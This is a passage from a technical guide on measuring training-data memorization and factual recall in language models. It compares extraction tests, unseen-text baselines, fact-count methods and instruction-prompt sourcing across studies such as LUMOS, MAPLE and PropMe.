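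The compression measure can also wrongly count a passage as memorized. Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 produce a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Llama 2's training ended. Both lines would count as memorized because their ratios of passage length to prompt length are above 1. The Brunson result is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, since the ratio is only 1.05 and the prompt reuses words from his remark. Cooper and colleagues had also loosened the rule for success, requiring a high average probability per token rather than an exact greedy copy. They changed the rule after the original program reported success in 11 of 16 runs even though the model had not written the target in those 11.

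The most common problem is predictable wording. A model can complete "The museum is open from Monday to" with "Friday" without having seen the page. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the same prefix test on seen and unseen text. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, which are in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the 32-billion-parameter base model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens.

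| Length of continuation | Exact matches, seen | Exact matches, unseen | Unseen rate as a share of seen rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

For short continuations, about a quarter of the apparent memorization may just be predictable wording. A 50-token match is much stronger evidence of memorization. Even the 5% in the table is too high, because it comes from a single match among 5,000 unseen passages, and that passage turned out to contain text from the training data. Barmina and colleagues give the match rate for unseen passages as 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Cooper and colleagues use 0.04% because their statistical method also allows for the next unseen passage.

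Like other dated splits, this one overstates memorization if the newer text is harder to predict. It could also understate memorization. Cooper and colleagues date the end of OLMo 2's training data to December 2023, while Ye and colleagues date it to March 2025, and any 2024 entries in the training data would make the rates for supposedly unseen text too high. Neither problem is likely to account for all of the difference between 0.74% and one contaminated match.

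Cooper and colleagues then used the unseen passages to decide how high a probability has to be before it counts as evidence. They calculated *P* for every passage and compared each seen passage with all *N* unseen ones:

(1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high) / (*N* + 1).

A small result means hardly any unseen text is as easy for the model to produce. To keep false alarms to about 0.1%, a seen passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest unseen passage. For 10-token continuations, that required a probability above 0.95, because the model also assigned very high probabilities to some unseen endings. For 50-token continuations, it required only a probability above 0.0000089. After subtracting the expected false alarms, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 1.06% of the seen passages with the short continuation and 2.64% with the long one. Although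 the long continuations had produced far fewer exact matches, they revealed more memorization, over three times as much as greedy decoding had found.

This procedure is very sensitive to mistakes in the unseen set. Twelve of the 5,000 unseen passages (0.24%) turned out to be training text. At the strictest setting, where a seen passage has to beat every unseen one, removing those twelve raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contamination of this kind makes the test too cautious, so claims of memorization made despite it are still sound, but in this case it hid most of the effect.

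Some researchers have concluded that verbatim output is poor evidence of memorization. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, for example, argue that models can complete text word for word without having trained on it. Cooper and colleagues reply that such studies treated near-duplicates of training text as unseen, so the models may have remembered the similar text they trained on.

### Memorized text that never comes out

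A passage can be memorized and still be practically impossible to extract from a model. Cooper and colleagues tested this with whole books on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They compared each book in the model's training data with a newer book by the same author. For Dan Brown, they scored every 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* and of his 2025 novel by the probability the model gave it after the preceding 50 tokens. They removed quotations of older texts from the new novel, since the model could have seen those, and used the novel's highest remaining score as the threshold for counting a stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized.

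That threshold was a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and the stretches of text above it cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. For text right at the threshold, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book is text that the model has a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that has a probability above the threshold and can be reproduced in a realistic number of attempts.

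The results for other books varied widely. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one stretch of it scored above its bar, so a tester can't infer much about memorization from exposure alone. The 68.5% also warrants more caution than the Wikipedia figures, because the bar is the highest score found in a single novel, and a different novel might have set it higher or lower. Cooper and colleagues give no error rate for the bar, but they report that 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualifies when they raise it by a factor of 100,000, so most of the result doesn't depend on the bar's exact value.

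### Copying when nobody asks for it

All of these tests are attempts to extract a particular passage from a model. Barmina and colleagues developed PropMe, a framework for comparing how much training text a model produces under such attempts with how much it produces when nobody is trying to extract any. They tested three base models: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; OLMo 3, with 32 billion; and DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on 30 billion tokens. Two-thirds of those tokens came from a Danish corpus called Dynaword and the rest from the Common Pile. They tested DFM Decoder on both corpora, which makes four pairings of model and corpus.

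Barmina and colleagues tested each pairing in five settings. In the first, the model received no prompt, only the marker that opens a document. In the second, it received one common word, such as "The". The next two used unseen sentences, with everyday ones from Tatoeba in one setting and ones selected for their similarity to the corpus in the other. The last setting was the prefix test. For each pairing, the researchers collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens per setting, with ten outputs per prompt in the settings that used prompts. They checked all 200,000 outputs against the full corpora with SimpleTrace.

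The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, leaving out loops of one repeated phrase.

| Setting | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 41.4 |
| One common word | 10.9 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
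| Sentence similar to the corpus | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Start of a training document | 13.6 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 |

To compare a setting with the prefix test, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score,

*p* / (*p* + *c*),

where *p* is the amount of copying in an ordinary setting and *c* the amount in the prefix test. A score of 0.5 means that both produce equally much. They measure copying mainly by near-verbatim recall. For Comma this was 0.0353 without a prompt and 0.0291 in the prefix test, which gives a score of 0.55.

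Natural sentences scored low in every pairing, between 0.02 and 0.20. Without a prompt, the scores were 0.55 for Comma, 0.51 for DFM Decoder on Dynaword and 0.74 for OLMo 3, but only OLMo 3's score was significantly above 0.5. DFM Decoder scored 0.22 on the Common Pile because it mostly writes Danish without a prompt. Prompting it with a single English word raised the score to 0.52.

For OLMo 3, a prefix test on 1,000 random documents did not give an upper bound on what the model copied unprompted. A model has not memorized most documents in a random sample, but when it is free to write anything, it tends to produce text that appeared many times in its training data. These results qualify the common view, found in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), that prompting with true training prefixes gives a loose upper bound on the memorized text an attacker could recover.

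Much of the matching text is boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues had a language model sort up to 100 matching outputs per setting, mostly the longest, into categories that the researchers then checked. Without a prompt, 72 of OLMo 3's 100 were code or coding exercises, while Comma's were largely software licences and code. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were formulaic notices of sales, rentals and auctions from old newspapers. About 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code. Of the rest, 8.7% had a 50-token match, compared with 41.4% of all its unprompted outputs.

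Boilerplate doesn't fully explain the higher rate without a prompt, because that 8.7% is still above the 6.3% that the prefix test produced on the same kind of text. Barmina and colleagues also counted only matches whose first 50 tokens occur once in the whole corpus. Comma produced such a match in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% in the prefix test. An unprompted model can therefore reproduce rare passages, which are the ones that matter for privacy, as well as licences.

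The propensity score has to be read alongside the raw amounts of copying, because two models with the same score can copy very different amounts. The score is also unstable when both amounts it compares are tiny. Barmina and colleagues give the example of 0.002 against 0.004, a score of 0.33. Adding 0.001 to the first amount raises the score to 0.43, but if both amounts were ten times larger, the same addition would raise it only to 0.34. The score also depends on how copying is measured. When the measure was how many outputs occur in full in a training document, DFM Decoder copied more from the Common Pile after everyday sentences than in the prefix test, with a score of 0.61. Many of those copies were outputs like "Thank you!", and the score fell to zero when Barmina and colleagues counted only full copies of at least 50 tokens.

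PropMe covers only base models, so its results may not carry over to chatbots. Post-training could make a model copy more or less, and it adds data that a tester would also have to index. PropMe also measures only verbatim and near-verbatim copying. Its natural sentences are not real user requests, and a request that names a book or its author without quoting the book might well produce more copying. Barmina and colleagues took the 50-token minimum from earlier research and did not check it against matched unseen text. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that the minimum is safe for encyclopaedia prose, but licences and code are more formulaic, so chance matches there could be longer.

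### Which passages go into the test

The choice of passages can limit a result as much as the choice of measure. Testers of Pythia can start from lists of sequences that its models are known to have memorized. These lists can help test, for example, whether rewording a prompt stops a model from reciting a passage. They can't show how common memorization is, because they include only passages that passed a memorization test. In the Wikipedia experiment, a list of exact 50-token matches would have contained 37 of the 5,000 seen passages and left out at least 100 others whose probability was high enough to count as evidence of memorization.

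A list of passages that the model reproduced successfully also over-represents text with many copies in the corpus. In Comma's prefix test, the model produced the true next 50 tokens in 0.9% of outputs when the 100-token training sequence occurred once in the corpus, and in 48.5% when it occurred ten times or more. The second group had only 26 prompts, so its exact percentage is uncertain, but the difference is very large.

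Drawing passages only from the last slice of the training data causes a different bias. Models lose some of what they have memorized as training continues, so recent text may be easier to extract than the rest. In a mild example, the share of Comma's prefix-test outputs with a long Common Pile match fell from 13.6% to 11.4% after training on 30 billion more tokens, a third of them still from the Common Pile.

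The last slice may also contain a different mixture of text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, trained on 2 trillion tokens in three phases. The team sampled the languages evenly for the first 150 billion tokens and the last 500 billion. In between, they used proportions closer to the amount of text available, which was 397 billion tokens for English and about 10 billion for Latvian. Passages from the final phase would therefore greatly over-represent Latvian compared with the training data as a whole. They would also include more repeated text, since the team used the Latvian data 2.35 times on average and the English data once. To estimate memorization across all of training, a tester would have to sample all three phases and record how often each passage had appeared in training.

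## How are factual questions built from the corpus?

Factual questions need more preparation than tests of verbatim memorization, because a corpus can state the same fact in many wordings. A tester must choose a fact, write a question with one correct answer, and find out how often the training data states the fact. Ye and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 in *LUMOS*, and their results show how much each choice affects the outcome.

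### From training text to multiple-choice questions

Ye and colleagues drew their web text from a 10% stratified sample of DCLM, a large web crawl, and from the Wikipedia part of Dolma 1.7. Their academic text came from peS2o, a collection of research papers. They searched these sources for entities, named things such as people, places, institutions and scientific concepts. The names came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, for web text and from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for academic text. They then used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to count the exact occurrences of each name in the whole pre-training mix.

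The "head" group contains the most frequent entities, up to the top third of a cumulative count. The "tail" group is the same size and contains entities whose names occur exactly once in the corpus. A filtering model discarded passages with little factual content. Qwen 2.5 32B, a language model from Alibaba, then wrote a four-option question about the entity in each remaining passage.

The unseen questions are all about events after the cutoff. Of these, 220 come from RealTime QA, a published collection of questions about the news, and 524 are based on Wikipedia articles about current events. Ye and colleagues asked every question once with greedy decoding and ten times with random sampling, and scored it by the share of correct answers.

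The table gives these scores as percentages, from prompts without worked examples. "Filtered" sets contain only questions that OLMo 2 models never answered correctly in open-ended form. Ye and colleagues use the filtered sets for their main results and report results on the unfiltered sets in an appendix.

| Questions | OLMo 2, 7 billion | OLMo 2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, web | 70.1 | 80.2 |
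| Seen, academic | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| Seen, head entities | 86.5 | 92.2 |
| Seen, tail entities | 53.6 | 68.2 |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, filtered | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, unfiltered | 24.6 | 41.8 |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 32.9 | 43.8 |
| Unseen, current events, unfiltered | 47.5 | 60.5 |

From results on the filtered sets, Ye and colleagues conclude that factual reliability depends more on exposure than on model size. Scores are clearly higher on seen material, but several factors besides exposure could have raised them.

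### A name is not a fact

The frequencies in *LUMOS* are counts of names. One example question asks which research centre Martin Winter founded at the University of Münster in 2008, and the answer is the MEET Battery Research Center. A count of "Martin Winter" would include other people with that name, and many pages about the right one would not mention the founding. So a head question can be about a fact that appears only once in the corpus, even if the name occurs thousands of times.

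The count is more informative for the tail. If a name occurs once, the passage that Qwen read is the only one that can contain facts about the entity under that name, though other passages may refer to it by another name. The smaller model's 33-point difference between head and tail is therefore a difference between famous and obscure names. It doesn't measure how accuracy rises with the number of times a particular fact appears in a model's training data.

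Each question's fact is in the training data because the question comes from a passage there, provided that Qwen kept to the passage. Ye and colleagues do not report having people check the questions against the passages. Human checks find many mistakes, even in questions that experts write. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by the Alice AI Team at the Russian company Yandex, describes testing an 80-billion-parameter model on medicine and law. A second expert answered each question without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third reviewed the disagreements. This led to corrections in about 20% of cases, many of them because the question was ambiguous or left out a condition.

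Some facts also change over time. Another example question in *LUMOS* asks who the head chef of Gordon Ramsay au Trianon is. Web pages from different years could name different chefs, and a model that names a later chef would be marked wrong.

### Four options make guessing easier

Another example asks for the architectural style of St. John in the Wilderness, a church in Nainital, India, and offers Modern, Gothic, Baroque and Renaissance. A model that knows what churches from British India usually look like would probably choose Gothic, the correct answer, without having read about this one. A question about a remark by William Lyon Mackenzie King on Canada's geography and history has four options, but only two of them mention geography or history, so anyone can discard the other two.

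Ye and colleagues compare the tail scores with 25%, the score expected from random guessing. They conclude that OLMo 2 retains some factual knowledge about entities that appear only once in its pre-training text. But 25% is too low a baseline if models can eliminate options without recalling the fact. A higher baseline lowers the estimated share of would-be wrong answers that recall corrects. The earlier formula gives this share as *r* = (*S* − *U*) / (1 − *U*), where *S* is the tail score and *U* is the score the model would have reached without recall.

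| Assumed score without recall | *r*, 7 billion | *r*, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, random choice | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| RealTime QA, filtered | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Current events, unfiltered | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The estimate for facts about entities mentioned only once varies by a factor of about three, depending on the baseline. None of these baselines is quite right, since news stories tend to involve better-known people and places than the rarely mentioned entities do. A tester could build a better baseline by having the same model write questions about equally obscure entities that are absent from the corpus, or avoid the problem by dropping the answer options.

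### What the failure filter does

The choice of unseen questions strongly affects the result. For current events, the smaller model's gap between seen web questions and unseen ones is 37 points with the filter and 23 without it, and the larger model's is 36 with the filter and 20 without it.

Both versions are imperfect estimates of the effect of exposure. The filter widens the gap by lowering scores on the unseen questions, and the seen questions had no comparable filter. Without the filter, some questions about recent events may have answers that were already in the training data, such as the name of a politician who has held the same office for years. This would narrow the gap. If the seen and unseen questions were otherwise equally hard, the effect of exposure would probably lie between the two gaps.

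On RealTime QA, the smaller model scored 24.6% on the unfiltered set and 33.9% on the filtered one, so removing questions that models could answer apparently made the set easier. This would mean the smaller model scored below 24.6% on the removed questions in multiple-choice form, slightly worse than random choice, although at least one OLMo 2 model had answered each of them without options. It seems more likely that the two versions differ in something besides the filter. Ye and colleagues note only that the sizes of the gaps vary. Until someone explains the higher filtered score, the RealTime QA results are weak support for any particular gap.

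Even without the filter, the two sets of questions may differ in style, difficulty and how plausible the wrong options are, because Qwen wrote the seen questions from single passages, while the RealTime QA questions already existed. A better design would have one model write both sets, with the same instructions, from the same kinds of page. Any failure filter would also have to apply to both sets.

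Ye and colleagues also tested only post-trained models on these questions, and post-training can add facts that a search of the pre-training corpus would not find. The score also depends on how well the model understands the task. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the smaller model's tail score from 53.6% to 63.3%, but its score on filtered RealTime QA rose only from 33.9% to 35.7%. Some of its apparent ignorance of rare facts therefore came from how the questions were asked. The larger model's tail score did not improve with examples. Base models can also be tested this way if the prompt includes worked examples, and the Alice AI Team uses five for its own factual questions.

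### Checking that the corpus states the fact

A stricter approach starts from the fact and searches for sentences that state it. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of short-answer questions this way in *MAPLE*. They began with a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia and used REBEL, a program that turns sentences into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "Italy, capital, Rome".

They then removed triplets whose subject and object shared words, because the question might give away the answer. They also removed triplets whose question had several correct answers, because a model could be marked wrong for giving a correct answer other than the expected one. For example, aspirin treats more than one condition, and Microsoft has had more than one headquarters. To find such cases, they used the database Wikidata and a language model that classified each question as having one answer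 or several. They also kept at most 300 triplets per relation, which left 3,254 in total.

Joo and colleagues checked each remaining triplet against OLMo 2's corpus in three steps:

1. They went back to the Wikipedia article and looked for sentences that mention both the subject and the object, including their other known names.
2. They ran REBEL on these sentences again and kept only those from which it extracted the same triplet. Two names can share a sentence for many reasons, and this step checks that the sentence states the right relation.
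3. They searched for the exact sentence in the corpus with infini-gram.

Only 1,303 triplets (40%) passed. Passing is good evidence that OLMo 2 was trained on a fact, but the rejected triplets can't serve as a set of unseen facts because, as Joo and colleagues point out, the corpus may well contain some of them in different words.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered 46.9% of these questions correctly and the 32-billion-parameter version 63.2%, with five worked examples in the prompt and no answer options. Both scores are well below those for seen web questions in *LUMOS*. The two question sets cover different facts, so the difference doesn't measure how much the options helped, but it suggests that a multiple-choice score of 70% or 80% is not the share of facts a model can produce unaided.

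In *MAPLE*, Joo and colleagues sort entities into head, torso and tail by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. Page views measure public interest, which may be a fair guide to how often an entity's name occurs in the corpus, but is a poorer guide to how often the corpus states a given fact about that entity.

### One fact, from passage to question

The invented museum page shows how these checks work together. It offers several facts, and some would make bad questions. Curators leave and collections grow, so the answers to "Who is the curator?" and "How many lamps are there?" may change. The building's past does not change, which makes this a better triplet:

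> Harrow Lane Lamp Museum, former use of building, herring cannery.

Suppose 40 documents in the corpus contain the museum's name. A tester runs a co-occurrence check, a search for documents containing both "Harrow Lane Lamp Museum" and "herring cannery", and finds six. The tester reads them and finds that four say the museum opened in a former cannery. The fifth is a tourist guide that lists the museum and, separately, a working cannery in the next town. The sixth says the café beside the museum used to be a cannery. The entity count is therefore 40, the co-occurrence count is 6, and the fact count is 4.

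Even the count of 4 is a minimum, because a blog might call the place "the lamp museum in the old fish-packing plant", which the search would miss. A stricter search would miss more. *MAPLE*, for example, requires both names to appear in one sentence. That rule would reject the page that the question came from, because the page gives the museum's full name only in its heading and the sentence about the cannery begins "The museum opened".

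The Alice AI Team gives a real example of the same difficulty in its description of how it rewrites training text. The source passage states that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703. In one rewrite, a guide on a riverboat tells tourists about a fortress that Peter I founded in 1703 and from which "our city" grew. A search for "Saint Petersburg" and "1703" would miss this rewrite because it doesn't name the city. Another rewrite also includes the years 1698, 1700, 1712 and 1721, which were added deliberately. A search for "Petersburg" and "1712" would find it, even though the city was not founded in 1712.

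Having established exposure, the tester writes the question in two forms:

- In what kind of building did the Harrow Lane Lamp Museum open?
- What did workers do in the Harrow Lane Lamp Museum's building before it became a museum?

The answer to the first question is "a former herring cannery", and the answer to the second is "they canned herring". The second question paraphrases the page and shares little of its wording, so a model is less likely to get it right just by continuing a familiar sentence. A model that answers only the first correctly may have memorized the sentence without being able to use the fact in other contexts.

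The tester also has to decide in advance which answers to accept. "A fish cannery" is probably close enough, while "an industrial building" is too vague. Joo and colleagues accept any output that contains the correct answer, so a model that lists several guesses could get credit.

Finally, the tester needs to know how easy the answer is to guess. One way is to ask the same questions about several invented museums, such as the Fennel Row Lamp Museum. If the model's answer is "a cannery" for many of those too, a correct answer about Harrow Lane is no evidence of memory. This control is easy to run, but a model might refuse to answer about a name it doesn't recognize, so real museums that are absent from the corpus would make a better comparison.

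### Assuming exposure instead of checking it

When a model's training data is unpublished, a tester has to assume which text the model has seen. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google do this for FACTS Parametric, a test presented in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Its 2,104 questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia supports every answer. The researchers assume that all large language models have trained on Wikipedia. This is reasonable for Wikipedia as a whole, but a given model's copy may have lacked a particular page or contained a version that didn't state the fact.

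Three people reviewed each question, confirmed the answer and found a supporting Wikipedia page. The answer key allows for small differences. For example, it lists the boiling point of triphosgene as 206 °C, but any answer from 203 to 206 °C counts as correct.

FACTS Parametric also selects questions that models fail, but the models have probably seen the answers to these questions. Cheng and colleagues gave the candidate questions to five open-weight models without web search and kept only those that all five answered wrongly, so that the test would stay difficult for the strongest models. The scores are therefore a poor measure of what share of Wikipedia's facts a model knows, and comparing them with scores on an ordinary unseen set would understate the effect of exposure. The filter in *LUMOS* has the opposite effect on current events.

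In the published results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 mini 16.0%. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of them and got 49.6% of the rest right. GPT-5 scored slightly below the older model o3 overall (55.7% against 57.0%) but higher on the questions it attempted (64.3% against 58.2%). A test set needs to count declined answers separately, or a cautious model will look like one that has learned less.

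### What a wrong answer means

Combining exposure with correctness gives four possible results. Ye and colleagues name each one after a likely cause, but all four have other explanations.

| Result | Name in *LUMOS* | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, correct | Robust memorization | Elimination of options, inference from related facts |
| Seen, incorrect | Knowledge attrition | Fact never learned, faulty question, prompt that the model handles badly |
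| Unseen, correct | Systematic generalization | Lucky guess, or an earlier source that the search missed |
| Unseen, incorrect | Epistemic void | Question that would be hard even after exposure |

The term "knowledge attrition" implies that the model once knew the fact and lost it. Testing only the finished model can't show this, because a tester would also need earlier checkpoints that answered the question correctly.

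Ye and colleagues also looked at the model's consistency on each question, measured as the share of its eleven answers that went to the option it chose most often, whether right or wrong. The smaller model averaged 93% on head entities, 74% on tail entities, and 74% and 73% on the filtered unseen sets. Its answers about entities that appeared once in its training text were therefore about as consistent as its answers about events after its training.

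The study's main evidence that the model stores facts it doesn't express is an 84% score on tail entities from classifiers trained on internal activations. This is the average score a classifier gave to correct answers, not the share of questions it answered correctly. A different classifier in the study chose among the four options, so its accuracy can be compared directly with the model's.

| Questions, 7-billion-parameter model | Model's accuracy (%) | Classifier's accuracy (%) |
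|---|---|---|
| Tail entities | 53.6 | 75.7 |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 32.9 | 52.9 |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, filtered | 33.9 | 34.6 |

The classifier beat the model by 22 points on tail entities, as one would expect if the model had stored facts that it failed to retrieve. But the classifier also beat it by 20 points on current events, where the model should have had no stored answer. The classifier may have learned to recognize what correct options tend to look like. The evidence is mixed, since the classifier had almost no advantage on RealTime QA. Still, a gap between classifier and model is not enough to show that a fact is in the weights.

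A more direct test is to ask each missed question again and sample several answers. In *MAPLE*, the smaller OLMo 2 answered 692 questions wrongly. Joo and colleagues then drew 20 random answers to each, at a setting that makes the output more varied, and the correct answer appeared at least once for 218 questions. The larger model answered 479 questions wrongly, and the same procedure produced the correct answer for 199 of them. Some of these successes must be lucky guesses, since the model had 20 attempts at each question.

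Joo and colleagues also used RECITE, in which the model writes out a relevant passage from memory and then answers from it. The model does this 20 times, and RECITE takes the most common answer. This corrected 161 of the smaller model's 692 wrong answers but made 39 of its 611 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 46.9% to 56.3%. A correct answer is less likely to be the most common of 20 by luck than to appear at least once, so at least some of the original failures were probably failures to retrieve a stored fact. But *MAPLE* has no matching set of facts the model hadn't seen, so it can't measure how many answers RECITE would correct without that exposure.

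### Missing documents and unlearned facts

A developer who sees a wrong answer wants to know whether the training data lacked the fact or the model failed to learn it. While working on its own model, the Alice AI Team found that a smaller model with web search did much better on short factual questions than a larger model without search. The facts were therefore available online, and the team tried to find out why the larger model did not know them.

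The team used search to collect useful pages for the questions and confirmed that training on them improved factual scores. It then looked for these pages in its training corpus. Of the useful pages among the top five search results, 35% were in the final corpus, 24% had been discarded by the team's filters, and 41% had never been in the raw collection. The team did not reuse these pages when it built the new corpus, since that would have tailored the training data to the test.

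These percentages are for pages, and a fact from a missing page may still appear elsewhere in the corpus. The improvement after training suggests that many of the facts were absent or too rare to learn. A wrong answer may therefore be due to missing data, which was very common even at a company with its own search engine.

When the team added the missing factual pages to a much larger corpus, long training runs did not bring the expected gains, and some scored lower than shorter runs had. The team thinks this happened because each useful fact had become a smaller part of the corpus. Repeating the data did not help, but training on reworded versions did.

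The team had already compared rewording with repetition in short experiments on encyclopaedia pages that contained the answers to a test. Training repeatedly on the original pages gave a score of 59.5%. Compared with that, rewritten pages alone raised the score by 2.3 points, originals with rewrites by 4.6, and originals with rewrites and question-and-answer pairs by 6.9. Question-and-answer pairs alone raised it by only 0.1 points. In these experiments, training on several wordings of a fact apparently taught the model more than repeating one wording.

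A model can have had very different exposure to two facts that occur equally often in its training text. For example, four documents that state where a lamp museum opened may be copies of one page or four independent accounts. A tester should therefore record the number of distinct wordings as well as the total number of occurrences.

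## How are instruction-format prompts built from the corpus?

When a tester writes a factual question, usually only the fact comes from the training data. With an instruction-format prompt, the request itself may be in the training data, along with a response and sometimes the chat formatting. A model can memorize any of these, so the tester has to know where each prompt came from.

Instruction-format prompts can come from three sources. The first is web crawls, which contain requests followed by responses in forums, exercises, how-to pages and posted chat logs. The second is the ready-made instruction collections that developers mix into pre-training data. Third, a tester can take an ordinary passage from the corpus and write an instruction that it answers. The corpus then normally contains the passage but not the instruction.

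### Requests in crawled text

Searching for requests with format rules takes the least compute. A program can look for lines that begin with "Q:" or "How do I", questions followed by a longer paragraph, numbered steps, or alternating names such as "User" and "Assistant". These rules are fast enough to run on a whole corpus, but how well they work depends on how the developers turned web pages into plain text.

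*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) describes several differences in the text and markup that corpora keep. C4's developers kept only lines that end in terminal punctuation. The line "How do I clean a brass lamp?" would pass that filter, but the heading "How to clean a brass lamp" would be removed. The extraction tool used for FineWeb keeps list markers but, in its default mode, does not mark headings. In the part of Dolma 3 that comes from converted PDFs, 74% of documents carry structural markup. A rule that matches marked headings would therefore find many how-to guides in the PDFs and miss similar guides in FineWeb. Reading some raw text from each source before writing the rules can help avoid this problem.

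The next step is to use a classifier, which can recognize a tutorial that fits none of the rules. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sort web pages into 24 formats, including question-and-answer forums, FAQs, tutorials and customer support. They used two versions of Llama 3.1 to label sample pages. The small version produced 1 million labels and the largest produced 80,000. They then trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate the labels and ran it on 200 billion tokens of web text.

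The classifier agreed with the largest model on 91.8% of pages overall and 80.5% in its worst category. These figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the largest model was at least 75% confident of the format. They also measure agreement with the largest model, which changed 3% of its labels when Wettig and colleagues reordered the categories and examples in its prompt.

Grouping pages automatically by similarity is a poor way to sort them by format. When Wettig and colleagues tried it, the groups mostly followed topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap was 0.46 with topic labels and 0.13 with format labels. A search for pages similar to a lamp-cleaning tutorial would probably find many pages about lamps and few other tutorials.

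Each page gets only one format label, for its most prominent format. The invented museum page would probably be labeled an organization's "about" page, and its question about brass lamps would go unlabeled. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents small annotation models that can give a document several of 18 content types, including instructional, question-and-answer and conversational text. Idahl and colleagues have released over three billion annotations, but none for the Pile, the Common Pile or Dolma 3, so a tester would have to run the annotation model on those. At the reported speed of 27 documents a second on one H100 processor, 100,000 documents would take about an hour. Idahl and colleagues compared the annotations with labels from Gemini 3 Pro, not with human judgments, and warn that the models may share errors.

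A person then has to read some of the results, because when the target is rare, even a good classifier can flag many pages wrongly. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 pages contain a usable request and response. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other pages will return 270 usable pages and 194 unusable ones. The auditor should read a sample of the flagged pages to estimate how many are unusable, and a sample of the rejected pages to see what the classifier missed.

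For each item, the auditor checks that the request makes sense without the rest of the page and that the response is complete and addresses the request. The response does not have to be correct. If a forum post recommends cleaning brass with toothpaste and the model repeats the post word for word, the repetition is still evidence of memorization.

The share of a corpus made up of requests and responses depends on how formats are defined. Wettig and colleagues, for example, count cooking recipes as tutorials and put discussion forums and comment sections in one category. Their labelled corpus is public, so a tester can add up the formats that fit the test, but the total will miss requests on pages whose main format is something else.

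### Instruction collections added on purpose

Developers often name the instruction collections they add, so the documentation is the first place to look. OLMo 3's midtraining stage includes question-answer text. *UltraBERT* (2026) lists the pre-training data of an encoder, a model that fills in missing words. The data include FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and 1.5 billion tokens from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The developers trained on the StackExchange text 2.33 times, and these passes made up 0.2% of the 2 trillion training tokens. They report that the model follows instructions without being shown examples, and they credit the instruction data for this.

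Instruction-following text makes up about 0.7% of K2-Horizon's released data by file size. This figure excludes forums and how-to pages in the web crawl. StackExchange threads are also web pages, so a tester has to count copies in both the StackExchange collection and the crawl.

Some developers pre-train models only on instruction data. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on three collections of instruction dialogues, with special tokens marking the start and end of each turn. A model can therefore learn a chat format before any fine-tuning.

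Chat logs are another type of collection. *ReSURE* (2025) describes three widely used ones:

- ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to share.
- WildChat has about 1 million ChatGPT conversations from 204,736 users.
- OpenAssistant has 161,443 messages, all written by people.

A tester can check whether a corpus contains one of these by searching for its requests. Very short requests will match unrelated pages, so searching for the request together with the first words of the response is better.

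Text with chat markers is not always instruction data. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) put 41,877 news articles and book excerpts into a chat template, with the title as the user's message and the text as the answer. A program that searches for turn markers would classify all of them as conversations. Dataset names can also be misleading. The same project used a fine-tuning set, known as a "thinking mode" dataset, in which only 0.5% of the 1.2 million examples contained reasoning.

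### Instructions written for existing passages

A language model can write very large numbers of instructions for ordinary passages. *Instruction Pre-Training* (Cheng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to improve training, but testers can use it too. The researchers first collected existing datasets in which each text comes with questions or tasks about it. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on these datasets to produce a "synthesizer", which reads a text and writes instruction-response pairs based on it.

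They then ran the synthesizer on 40 million of the 200 million web texts in their corpus, in two rounds of 20 million each. It generated about five pairs per text, or 200 million pairs and about 10 billion tokens in total. In the second round, they gave the synthesizer a first-round text and its pairs before each new text, which encouraged it to generate similar kinds of task. Finally, they used templates to vary the wording of the instructions and attached the pairs to their source texts for pre-training.

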